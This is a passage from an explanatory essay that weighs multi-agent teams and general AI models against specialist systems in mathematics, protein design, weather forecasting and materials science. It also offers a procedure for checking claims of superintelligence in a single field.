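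Adding agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern holds, teams will become less useful on any fixed set of tasks as models improve, which would weaken the case for the patchwork hypothesis. But the 45% threshold is an average and may not apply to every kind of work. The statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations the researchers had held back.

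Anthropic reported a larger gain for the research feature in its Claude chatbot. A lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 plans the research and creates several helpers, which run on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and search at the same time. On the company's internal test, this team did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. When asked to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided the companies among its helpers and found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

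Most of that gain probably came from extra computing. Anthropic's single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text a language model reads or writes) as an ordinary chat. Its teams use about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem.

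However, a single agent may have no good way to use so many tokens. The software truncated the lead agent's context at 200,000 tokens, while each helper started with an empty context. The team therefore improved the product, even if the result doesn't show much about whether teamwork is better than the same amount of work by one agent. The two studies are also easier to reconcile because Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed, while Anthropic let it grow.

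Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested whether teams do better because they use more tokens. Multi-hop questions, such as where the director of a particular film was born, require linking several facts. When single agents and teams had the same number of tokens for thinking, the single agents did as well or better. Some of the teams' apparent advantage in other studies came from flaws in the benchmarks and in the controls that companies provide for limiting a model's thinking.

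Their explanation uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If one agent reads some documents and sends a summary to another, the summary can't contain more information about the answer than the documents did. If the answer is Y, the documents are X and the summary is M, then I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A single agent that made perfect use of everything it read would therefore lose nothing by working alone.

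Real agents don't make perfect use of what they read, especially when there is a lot of it. The inequality also doesn't account for the effort of working things out. A completed crossword contains no information that couldn't be worked out from the clues and a dictionary, but it saves the reader the work of solving it. Tran and Kiela accept that teams can compete when a single agent handles its material badly or when the team has more computing power. Long projects often meet both conditions, so Tran and Kiela's result on short chains of facts doesn't rule out an advantage for teams on long projects.

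### Sequential tasks and faster teams

One result seems to contradict the finding that teams are bad at sequential work. Cognizant's *Beyond big models* describes MAKER, a system in which more than a million small agents solved without error a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that needed over a million moves. No AI model had managed this alone.

Checking each move matters a great deal in a sequence that long. If an agent makes one mistake in every thousand moves, its chance of completing a million moves correctly is practically zero. If three independent agents vote on each move, the chance rises to about 5%, and with five it is about 99%. But the agents can decide each move from the current position of the discs and a simple rule, so they have very little to pass on. The planning tasks that Kim and colleagues used apparently require much more shared context, so the sequential nature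 of a task may not be enough to explain why teams fail at it.

MAKER is better evidence of reliability than of generality. A few lines of ordinary code can also produce all million moves, and the General Problem Solver solved smaller versions of the puzzle decades ago.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, propose a more systematic way to predict when teams will help. Engineers have studied for decades how to divide work among many computers, and the researchers apply the same theory to teams of language models. The best-known law in that field is Amdahl's. If a share *p* of a job can be divided among *n* workers, the largest possible speed-up is

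1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

Amdahl's law limits how much faster a team can finish a job than a single agent. If 90% of the job can be divided among agents, ten agents can finish it at most 5.3 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can do it more than ten times as fast. If only half can be divided, the limit is twice as fast. Frontier's *Language model teams as distributed systems* (2026), a summary of the version published in November, reports that teams follow classical laws of distributed computing, and that centralised and decentralised teams have the different weaknesses the theory predicts. But finishing sooner makes a team more capable only if there is a deadline.

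The teams in these comparisons with single agents were all made up of general language models, so the results are more relevant to what general AIs could achieve together than to whether narrow ones can be general in combination. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats reaching AGI and going beyond it as separate stages, and lists large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AGI to superintelligence. A fair test of the patchwork hypothesis would need members that fail badly outside their own fields, and none of these experiments had them.

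### A theoretical case for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, argue mathematically that a team of specialists should beat a single model. They call their first argument the Average Trap. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its average error over all its tasks, so if different tasks need different settings, the resulting settings are a compromise.

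Suppose a model has one parameter and is used equally for two tasks. The first task goes best when the parameter is 0 and the second when it is 1, and the error on each is the squared distance from the best setting. The model's total error is lowest at 0.5, where it has an error of 0.25 on each task. Two specialist models, one set to 0 and the other to 1, would each have no error on their own task.

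The compromise disappears if the single model has two parameters and can tell which task it is facing, because it can use one parameter for each task. Large models have billions of parameters. In their second argument, Liao and colleagues assume that the model is large enough to fit all its training examples. At least one setting of such a model's parameters works for every task in the training data without compromise. The model might still do worse than specialists on new examples, but the Average Trap doesn't show that it must.

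The second argument compares how quickly errors shrink as the number of training examples, *N*, grows. Leaving out some constants, Liao and colleagues estimate the errors as

- single model: N^(−1/D)
- team: K × N^(−1/d)

Here *D* is the number of dimensions needed to describe the inputs for all tasks together, *K* is the number of specialists, and *d* is the number of dimensions in the most complex speciality. With a million examples, 12 dimensions overall, 3 in each speciality and 10 specialists, the single model's error is 0.32 and the team's is 0.10. With 100 specialists and everything else the same, the team's error rises to 1.00, which is worse than the single model's. Under the formula, the team does better only when there are enough examples for the number of specialists.

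The comparison also makes different assumptions about the specialists and the single model. Liao and colleagues describe real tasks as occupying small, simple regions within a much larger space. They let each specialist exploit that structure but assume that the single model has to learn the whole space, as if it couldn't discover the regions for itself. They also assume ideal routing, in which no task goes to the wrong specialist, but recognising which of many regions a task belongs to may be a large part of the difficulty. Their argument is good when tasks have little in common and are easy to tell apart, but much weaker when tasks overlap.

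### Coordination as a skill

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) drops the assumption that specialists can be combined without using any resources. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, worked with two economists to build a mathematical model of firms whose workers may be people or AIs. The model separates competence, how well a worker does particular tasks, from coordination, how well a worker works with others.

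In an example from Imas and colleagues, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. The firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in each skill. A coder alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

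Copies of one AI can't form such a mosaic, because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses. A thousand copies of an AI that scored 9 and 1 would still have a competence of 1.8. But the model assumes there is only one type of AI. With two types, one like the coders and one like the writers, a team of AIs would benefit as much as a team of people, which is a small-scale version of the patchwork hypothesis.

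The benefit also depends on coordination. In the example, output per worker in a firm of *m* workers is

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

- L is the firm's competence.
- The second factor is the gain from dividing the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off.
- The third is the effect of coordination, where c is the members' average coordination score. If c is below 1, this factor shrinks as the firm grows.

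The table applies the formula to teams with a competence of 5. In the example, people score 0.75 as coders or writers and 0.97 as specialist coordinators.

| Average coordination | Output per worker, team of 6 | Team of 100 | Team of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 13.8 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| 0.97 | 21.1 | 24.6 | 23.3 |
| 1.05 | 24.7 | 35.6 | 40.6 |

At 0.75 the best team size is six, and the members of a very large team get in one another's way. Above 1, which Imas and colleagues call "supercooperative", each additional worker makes the others more productive. Higher competence would multiply all the figures in a row by the same amount, so the best size would stay the same. Better models alone would therefore not make large teams worthwhile, so coordination can be the bottleneck.

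Imas and colleagues call the formula a little "ad hoc" and say that their scenarios aren't forecasts. The formula also measures how much a firm produces, whereas a claim of generality is about how many kinds of task the firm can do. They do give a reason to measure coordination separately, and some evidence that current AI is poor at it. They cite a 2025 study in which teams of language models failed at between 41% and 87% of their tasks, though that range would be more informative with a single-agent score for comparison. Stronger evidence comes from Ord and from Bertalanič and Fortuna, who found in 2026 that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer.

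Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to the abilities of single agents over long tasks. OpenAI's researchers have found that agents trained as a team easily end up working independently instead of dividing the work. If Brown is right, coordination among the 10,000 agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof may have contributed less than their number suggests, although his estimate wasn't for that proof in particular.

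Anthropic's early teams of agents coordinated poorly. Some lead agents created 50 helpers for a simple question. When one lead agent told its helpers to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Staff improved coordination by writing rules about how many helpers to use and how to describe each job, so part of the coordination came from people.

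Testing agents one at a time would miss this skill. In the example of the firm, the specialist coordinators score 1 for both coding and writing, the lowest of anyone, yet adding two of them to twelve specialists raises total output from 165.3 to 182. An evaluator could measure a coordinator's effect in AI by keeping the members, tools and budget fixed and changing only the agent that coordinates them.

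## Comparing general models with specialised ones on the same work

General models should catch up with specialists as they improve if one model can be broad without giving up skill. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that limited resources favour specialisation, in which case a system that puts all its capacity into one kind of task should stay ahead. By late 2026, results varied by field. General models had overtaken the specialists of 2024 in mathematics. They led on some protein tasks but trailed badly on another, and they did not compete in predicting hurricane paths.

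A general model can lose to a specialised one and still be an AGI. Most definitions require roughly human-level ability, and a model could play chess far worse than a chess engine yet beat nearly everyone. These contests can show whether the best performance requires a specialised model.

### Mathematics

In 2024 the strongest mathematical systems were specialists. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved geometry problems about as well as contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI claims AI breakthrough, says its model solved 80-year-old math problem*. That July its successor and a second specialist, AlphaProof, together scored 28 out of 42 on that year's problems, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days to solve some of them. A year later, general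 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary English within the contestants' time limit. Google's model had some special preparation, including a collection of good solutions and general tips on olympiad problems.

The famous results of 2026 all came from general families of models.

| Result | Model | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem, May | Internal OpenAI model | Checked and improved the proof |
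| Navier–Stokes problem, September | Internal OpenAI model, many agents | Chose the problem, moved agents and ideas between groups |
| 372 results on open problems, October | Internal OpenAI model, almost always one agent | Posed about 4,000 problems |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Internal version of Claude | Chose the approach |

The most explicit evidence of generality comes from the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An OpenAI model used ideas from algebraic number theory to find arrangements with more pairs than his conjecture allowed. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for the problem or for mathematics, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal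 AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem*. Samuel Mansfield, quoted in Philenews' *Η AI νίκησε τον Erdős*, thought AI might be especially suited to a problem that needs knowledge from many areas. This supports the case for breadth, although all the areas were within mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed, and it had been open since 1859. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with an internal version of Claude. In his announcement, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The credit therefore goes to a mathematician and a general model together. The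 proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and two groups of Lean experts confirmed it a day later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

A general model can also appear to solve a problem when it has only found the answer. In 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) explains that it had found solutions on the internet that others had overlooked. Old tests can also overstate a general model's ability, because its training data covers much of the internet and is more likely to include the test questions than the known set of examples used to train a narrow program.

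Differences in computing power also complicate the comparison. OpenAI says that almost all of the October results came from a single agent with a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, which rules out another large group of agents. But training the model took far more computing than training the olympiad specialists of 2024, and nobody gave a modern specialist the same 4,000 problems. General models have passed those older specialists, but this doesn't show that broad training beats narrow training when both use the same amount of computing.

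A general model's success in mathematics does not show that the skill carries over to other work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that such models can settle the hardest questions in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics suits machine training unusually well because a computer can check the answers. A general model's mathematical ability may come mostly from extensive practice at mathematics, in which case the model is partly specialised.

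### Protein design

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and a designer has to choose both the shape and the sequence that will produce it. Specialised models have done most of this work in recent years. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes one that OpenAI trained, GPT-4b micro. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general GPT-6 models could design shapes and sequences with reasoning and ordinary code.

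In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, each marked with the place where a small new protein should attach. It wrote code that generated shapes for the new proteins. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then proposed sequences, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 18 attached to one target and 8, 5, 3 and 1 to the others, so every target had at least one success, but more than half the successes were for a single target.

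The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported rates higher than 10.9%, but the figures are hard to compare because they depend on how strictly each team filters its candidates and what it counts as binding. A fair comparison would apply the same filter to both models' shapes and test them in the same laboratory.

The computer tests do compare general models with specialised ones. The last row uses a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the predicted structure matches the real one.

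| Task | General model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a required fragment | Internal model, 43.7% | RFdiffusion, 27.8% |
| Design a protein with a required overall shape | Internal model, 18.9% | Proteina, 17.1% |
| Predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein | GPT-6.2, about 93% | DiffDock-L, 50% |
| Predict a whole structure from its sequence | Internal model, 0.38 | ESMFold2, 0.93 |

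IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* reports the figures for small molecules and whole structures, and Infobae reports those for shapes. The middle column includes two different general models, so the table doesn't describe any one system. RFdiffusion dates from 2023 and DiffDock-L from 2024, so some of the general models' lead may be due to their being newer. Designs from GPT-6.2, the model that Onava tested, scored slightly below RFdiffusion's on the computer measures.

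The specialist is still far ahead in structure prediction, the task AlphaFold made famous, but the general models are improving. Their average score rose from 0.16 for GPT-5.6 to 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for the internal model, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026). Three scores are too few to project when, or whether, the gap will close. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* that the structural biologist Martin Pačesa expects specialists to stay ahead on most individual tasks.

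OpenAI hasn't disclosed which biological data it used in training, so it is difficult to separate memory from skill. In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 received the shapes of small binding proteins without their sequences and had to write new ones. For three known proteins, 109 of 189 designs worked (58%), compared with 14 of 107 (13%) for three unpublished shapes. Memory could explain that gap, but results also varied among the known proteins, with 85% of designs working for one target and 14% for another, so the new shapes may simply have been hard. Of the 123 successful designs, 38 shared only 30% to 50% of their sequence with the original, so the model wasn't just repeating memorised sequences in those cases.

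The firm Phylo has results similar to OpenAI's. Xinming Tu of Phylo tested general models on little-known bacterial proteins and found that the latest Claude models predicted their sequences better than specialised protein language models did, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. Little-known proteins are a sensible test because a model's training data is less likely to include text about them.

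General models are easier to adapt to new requests, an advantage that a table of scores doesn't show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes researchers switching between tasks by changing the prompt, and specifying in words how many coils or strands a protein should have. Specialised models accept particular kinds of input, and a new kind may require different software or more training. A scientist with an unusual request might reasonably choose a general model even if it scores slightly lower.

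### Hurricane forecasts

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, through 6 September 2026, Google DeepMind's cyclone model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength. The best strength forecasts came from HCCA, a method that combines several models and corrects their biases.

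The comparison covers storms in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. It ends a month before Isaias became the season's only Atlantic hurricane (WSB Radio, *Atlantic sees fewest named storms since 2014*, 2026), so all its evidence about full hurricanes comes from the Pacific. Isaias is only a single case, but it fits the pattern, since DeepMind's model placed its landfall in the Florida Panhandle while conventional models first pointed to Louisiana.

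The official forecast is also an unusual benchmark, because the Center's forecasters consult DeepMind's model along with others and deliberately give up some accuracy for consistency. An evacuation order that changes every six hours is little use. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell had the smallest errors overall but changed much more from one to the next. James Franklin, a former head of the Center's forecasters, thought the official forecast had settled on Lowell's track sooner. The 30% therefore measures a lead in accuracy over forecasters who were also aiming for consistency.

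*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey from August 2026, concludes that no agent built on a language model matches the specialised systems at numerical weather prediction. Language models can still answer questions about weather data. In *Zephyrus* (2025), models with access to the data and suitable tools answered up to 61.2% of questions correctly, while models with only text descriptions answered 17% correctly. All the models failed at global climate forecasts three months ahead.

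DeepMind's weather model is specialised compared with a chatbot, but general compared with a model built only for hurricanes. Ferran Alet, who leads the company's cyclone work, told AFP that Google has no hurricane-specific model and uses the same one for everyday weather (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026). Forecasters used to need two kinds of model, because global air currents steer a storm while small-scale processes near its centre determine its strength. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes one model that predicts both a storm's path and its strength, trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of almost 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, it had an advantage of more than a day over other leading models.

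The broader weather model did better in that comparison, but narrower models can still compete. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) found that a model built only for tropical cyclones had lower errors in storm strength than GenCast, an earlier global weather model from DeepMind, and used much less computing. Models can be more or less specialised, and a result at one level of breadth may not hold at another.

### Training one model on many tasks

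Finished products differ in size, age and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of breadth. Comparisons within one field can have the same problem. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested weather models on 178 cyclones but acknowledges that it can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) because the storms and model versions also changed. A controlled study trains the same design on one set of tasks and then on a wider set.

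In *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), researchers from 21 institutions pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. They trained a control model called RT-1 on the pooled data and compared it with models trained on a single laboratory's data. At laboratories with little data of their own, the pooled version's success rate was 50% higher on average. Data from other robots had improved its performance, an effect called positive transfer.

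The result reversed where a laboratory already had plenty of data. On one large set of tasks, RT-1 succeeded 92% of the time after training only on that robot's data and 73% after training on the pooled data. A much larger model trained on the pooled data reached 91%, so the small model apparently lacked the capacity to learn from all of it at once.

The larger model's success rate on skills that appeared only in another robot's data rose from 27.3% to 75.8% after pooled training. Most of that gain came from the other robot's data, since the rate fell to 42.8% when the researchers left that data out.

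Training a model on more languages can make it less accurate if its size stays the same. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) trained models of the same size on different numbers of languages, then tested whether each model could tell if one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy fell from 71.8% with seven languages to 67.7% with a hundred. Languages with little text benefited at first from training alongside others, but as more were added, competition for the model's capacity outweighed the benefit. A larger model recovered part of the lost accuracy.

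Both studies support the argument from limited resources when model size is fixed. They also show why the argument weakens as models grow, and why breadth helps most where data is scarce. This may partly explain why general models do better in mathematics than in weather forecasting. Mathematical arguments are much more like the text and code that language models learn from than pressure and wind readings are. That explanation is a guess, and testing it would take a controlled study at the scale of a frontier model.

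### When the general model calls a specialist

A language model that passes a question about a storm to DeepMind's model can give an excellent forecast without being able to make one itself. The forecast should be credited to the two models together, just as a result from a model in a harness should be credited to both. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends keeping the numerical forecast fixed and measuring what the language model adds, such as clearer warnings or a quicker response. It advises against reporting those gains as better meteorology.

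Suppose a specialised model's forecast, sent out with a standard form letter, gets the right warning to 60% of districts in time (all figures are invented). A general model gets it to 20% working alone and 75% using the forecast. The general model should be credited with the 15 points it added by using the forecast well, but not with the other 60, which didn't depend on it.

The same method applies within a single project. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes in OpenAI's main protein test, so that step counts as its own, including the code it wrote for the purpose. The sequences came from SolubleMPNN and part of the selection from other specialists. Infobae concludes that the model's intrinsic ability covers the shape and not the whole process. (OpenAI also had GPT-6.2 write sequences in separate experiments, but that is not the same as one complete design from start to finish.)

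Anyone who claims that such a product is an AGI should also say how it handles a task for which it has no specialist. Choosing the right tool and noticing when its answer is absurd are general skills, and an evaluator can test them by swapping in a faulty specialist without warning.

People also use specialised models, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. According to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), hurricane forecasters blend several AI and conventional models, then interpret the results before deciding what to tell the public.

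### What cost adds

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. The model produced 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or nearly eleven attempts per result. If failures cost as much as successes, then counting failures, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000. Only 63% of the results were full solutions, so each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. That is still cheap for a problem on which mathematicians might have spent years.

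Weather agencies, by contrast, do the same job many times a day. Google DeepMind's specialised model makes a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of the company's AI chips, and the company now runs 1,000 scenarios for each storm. A general model would have to be accurate and very cheap to run to replace it.

The choice depends on volume. If a specialist costs *F* to build and *s* each time someone uses it, and a general model costs *g* each time, the specialist becomes cheaper after

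F ÷ (g − s)

uses. With invented figures of $2 million to build the specialist, 1 cent for each use of it and $2 for each use of the general model, that is about a million uses. A forecasting service or a large invoice department might get there quickly, while a biologist with one strange protein never will. The biologist also saves the expertise needed to run several specialised programs together, which OpenAI describes as substantial.

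Specialised models may stay in use long after general models can do the same work equally well, so their continued use wouldn't show that the specialised models are better at it.

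## Judging claims about one field: materials science, space exploration and culture

Some companies promise "superintelligence" in one field rather than claiming to build AGI. The start-up Harmonic is aiming for "mathematical superintelligence" instead of AGI, according to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025). It announced "the first mathematical superintelligence app" together with its gold-medal result at the 2025 olympiad. Yet *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance*, Harmonic's technical account of the same system, calls it only a step towards mathematical superintelligence.

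Microsoft uses the word "superintelligence" about medicine, and Lila Sciences, which builds automated laboratories, uses it about science as a whole. Brodsky, in *The scientific sprint*, quotes Lila's co-founder Geoffrey von Maltzahn, who defines scientific superintelligence as carrying out the scientific method better than humans "at every step of the process". This definition is demanding because failure at any one step would refute a claim to have met it.

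A claim about AI ability in a field combines a level, such as human or superhuman, with a breadth, which is the whole field. A chess engine has chess superintelligence, but this is not evidence of breadth because chess is a single task. Medicine and science each include many kinds of work, and an announcement usually comes with evidence about one or two of those kinds.

Lila Sciences' *Our Mission* describes a single general platform for science in place of many narrow tools, so it claims that one system can serve a very large field. The company's *Scientific Superintelligence* (2026) compares the present moment in science to Deep Blue's victory. The comparison is unfortunate because Deep Blue could only play chess, and the game's rules made its win clear to everyone. Science has no world champion to beat, so claims about it need a different kind of test.

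### A procedure for checking a field claim

1. List the distinct kinds of work in the field. The list should come from textbooks or job descriptions, because an announcement will naturally dwell on the work its product does well.
2. For each kind of work, find out what AI has done unaided. This means recording the exact system and whatever people supplied, checked or changed.
3. Look for success on new problems, whose answers the system could not have seen in training.
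4. Ask whether the parts connect without people. One program's output has to be usable by the next, and something has to notice when an early step has gone wrong.

A system should still count as unaided if a person sets its goal, since human scientists also take goals from employers and funders, but not if a person quietly fixes the result.

The fourth step is easy to neglect. Suppose AI completes each of four stages of a project in an hour, but a person needs a full day between stages to check and reformat the results. The project takes three days and four hours. Making the AI ten times faster would speed up every stage but save less than four hours overall.

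Microsoft's medical claim shows how the procedure works. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives 80% for the system and 20% for the physicians, apparently for a different setting of the system. The test compared a system that combines models from several companies with physicians who worked without colleagues, reference books or AI.

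Diagnosis is also only one part of medicine. Doctors examine patients, treat them, explain the risks and follow them up. The journal chooses its cases because they are difficult and instructive, so the result can't show how often the system would raise a false alarm about a healthy person. Microsoft presents its consumer product Copilot Health as an early step towards medical superintelligence, but the product is not intended to give clinical diagnoses, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare*. The evidence supports a claim of superhuman performance on hard written cases, against doctors without their usual tools, which is remarkable but far narrower than superhuman performance across medicine.

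### Materials science

Developing a new material involves four tasks: proposing an arrangement of atoms, making the material, measuring the product, and deciding whether the measurements match the proposal. AI systems have worked on all four, with more success at some than at others.

Google DeepMind's GNoME, published in 2023, predicted which crystals would be stable. It generated candidates, largely by altering known crystals, and used a neural network to estimate their energy. Standard physics calculations then checked the promising candidates, and the results were used to train the network further. A crystal counted as stable if no combination of competing compounds made from the same elements had lower energy. GNoME produced 2.2 million structures, of which about 380,000 were the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

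A crystal with a low calculated energy may still be uninteresting or even impossible to produce. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of automated laboratories, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's candidates were novel, credible and useful all at once. Some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. The criticism shows that a count of stable structures is a poor measure of progress in the field, though it doesn't show that GNoME's energy estimates were wrong.

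The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory took on the other three jobs. Software trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed and heated the powders. An instrument fired X-rays at each sample, and a program identified the compounds from the pattern the X-rays produced. If the target was missing, another program proposed a new recipe. In November 2023 the team announced that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted.

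In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed the last step. In the predicted crystals, every element had its own fixed positions, but in real materials two elements often share positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew, and that the A-Lab had discovered nothing new.

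In a 2026 correction, the A-Lab team stood by 36 of its 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* summarises the amended record as 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63%. The team also narrowed "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, which weakens the original claim much more than the loss of four compounds does. A student who proves Pythagoras' theorem without having seen a proof shows real ability but adds nothing to mathematics. The A-Lab's result is similar, except that its recipes came from a literature that may have covered closely related materials. The result shows that robots and software can run a synthesis campaign for 17 days, but it is weak evidence that they can recognise a discovery.

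The same difficulty came up again with MatterGen, a Microsoft model published in January 2025. It generates crystals with properties the user requests, such as a particular stiffness or magnetism, instead of screening candidates. The researchers requested a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, had one of the suggested compounds made, and measured 169. But Juelsholt later argued that the compound was a disordered material that chemists had first reported in 1972 and that was in MatterGen's training data. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites his paper, subtitled "MatterGen predicts compounds from the training dataset", among other warnings of this kind. If he is right, the sample still had roughly the requested stiffness, but the result is no longer evidence that MatterGen can design something new.

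Later systems do better where success is easy to measure. A laboratory called Rainbow used four robotic modules to carry out 3,648 syntheses of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny particles whose composition affects the colour they glow. It optimised the brightness and purity of the light at six target colours, then increased production 30-fold. Its results could be judged by measuring the light, without settling the identity of each crystal. But people had chosen the family of materials and the goals beforehand, so Rainbow shows skill at optimisation in a small part of the field.

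The most ambitious attempt to connect the parts is a new version of the A-Lab for materials that air would spoil. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), an agent built on a language model proposed compositions for lithium conductors, which could be used in batteries, and reasoned about the results to choose what to propose next. The number of samples that were both pure enough and conductive enough rose from 1 in the agent's first 75 (1.33%) to 4 in its last 75 (5.33%).

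Those percentages represent one successful sample in the earlier group and four in the later one. If the agent had learned nothing and the five successes were divided at random between the groups, the later group would still have had at least four of them about 18% of the time. The improvement may well be real, but establishing it would require a much longer campaign, preferably alongside a second one in which a simple search program chose the samples.

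By 2026 AI was used in every kind of work on the list, and individual laboratories had connected several of them. The disputes about the A-Lab and MatterGen were both about how to interpret results, and in both cases outside chemists found the problem after publication. To support a claim about materials science as a whole, a system would need to detect such problems in its own results.

### Space exploration

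NASA's Perseverance rover, on Mars since February 2021, is a good case because it uses both kinds of AI compared in the last section. But it is only one mission, and nothing below applies to designing a rocket or keeping astronauts alive. The table shows what does each part of the rover's work and what is left to people.

| Work | Who or what does it | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a route | Human planners, and Claude for two drives | Check and amend the route |
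| Driving between waypoints | AutoNav | Set limits and no-go zones |
| Choosing rocks to examine | AEGIS, when Earth is out of contact | Set the criteria |
| Scheduling the day | Onboard Planner | Choose the activities |
| Engineering and fault repair | Engineers | Nearly all of it |

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA, describes the drives in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude studied orbital photographs and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and plotted a path of waypoints, the fixed points where the rover takes up new instructions.

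JPL's engineers did a good deal of the work around this drive, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. They first gave Claude data and know-how from years of driving. Claude then built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's special language. The engineers ran the plan through their usual simulation, which checks more than 500,000 variables. Ground-level photographs that Claude hadn't seen gave them a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor, so they divided the route more finely there.

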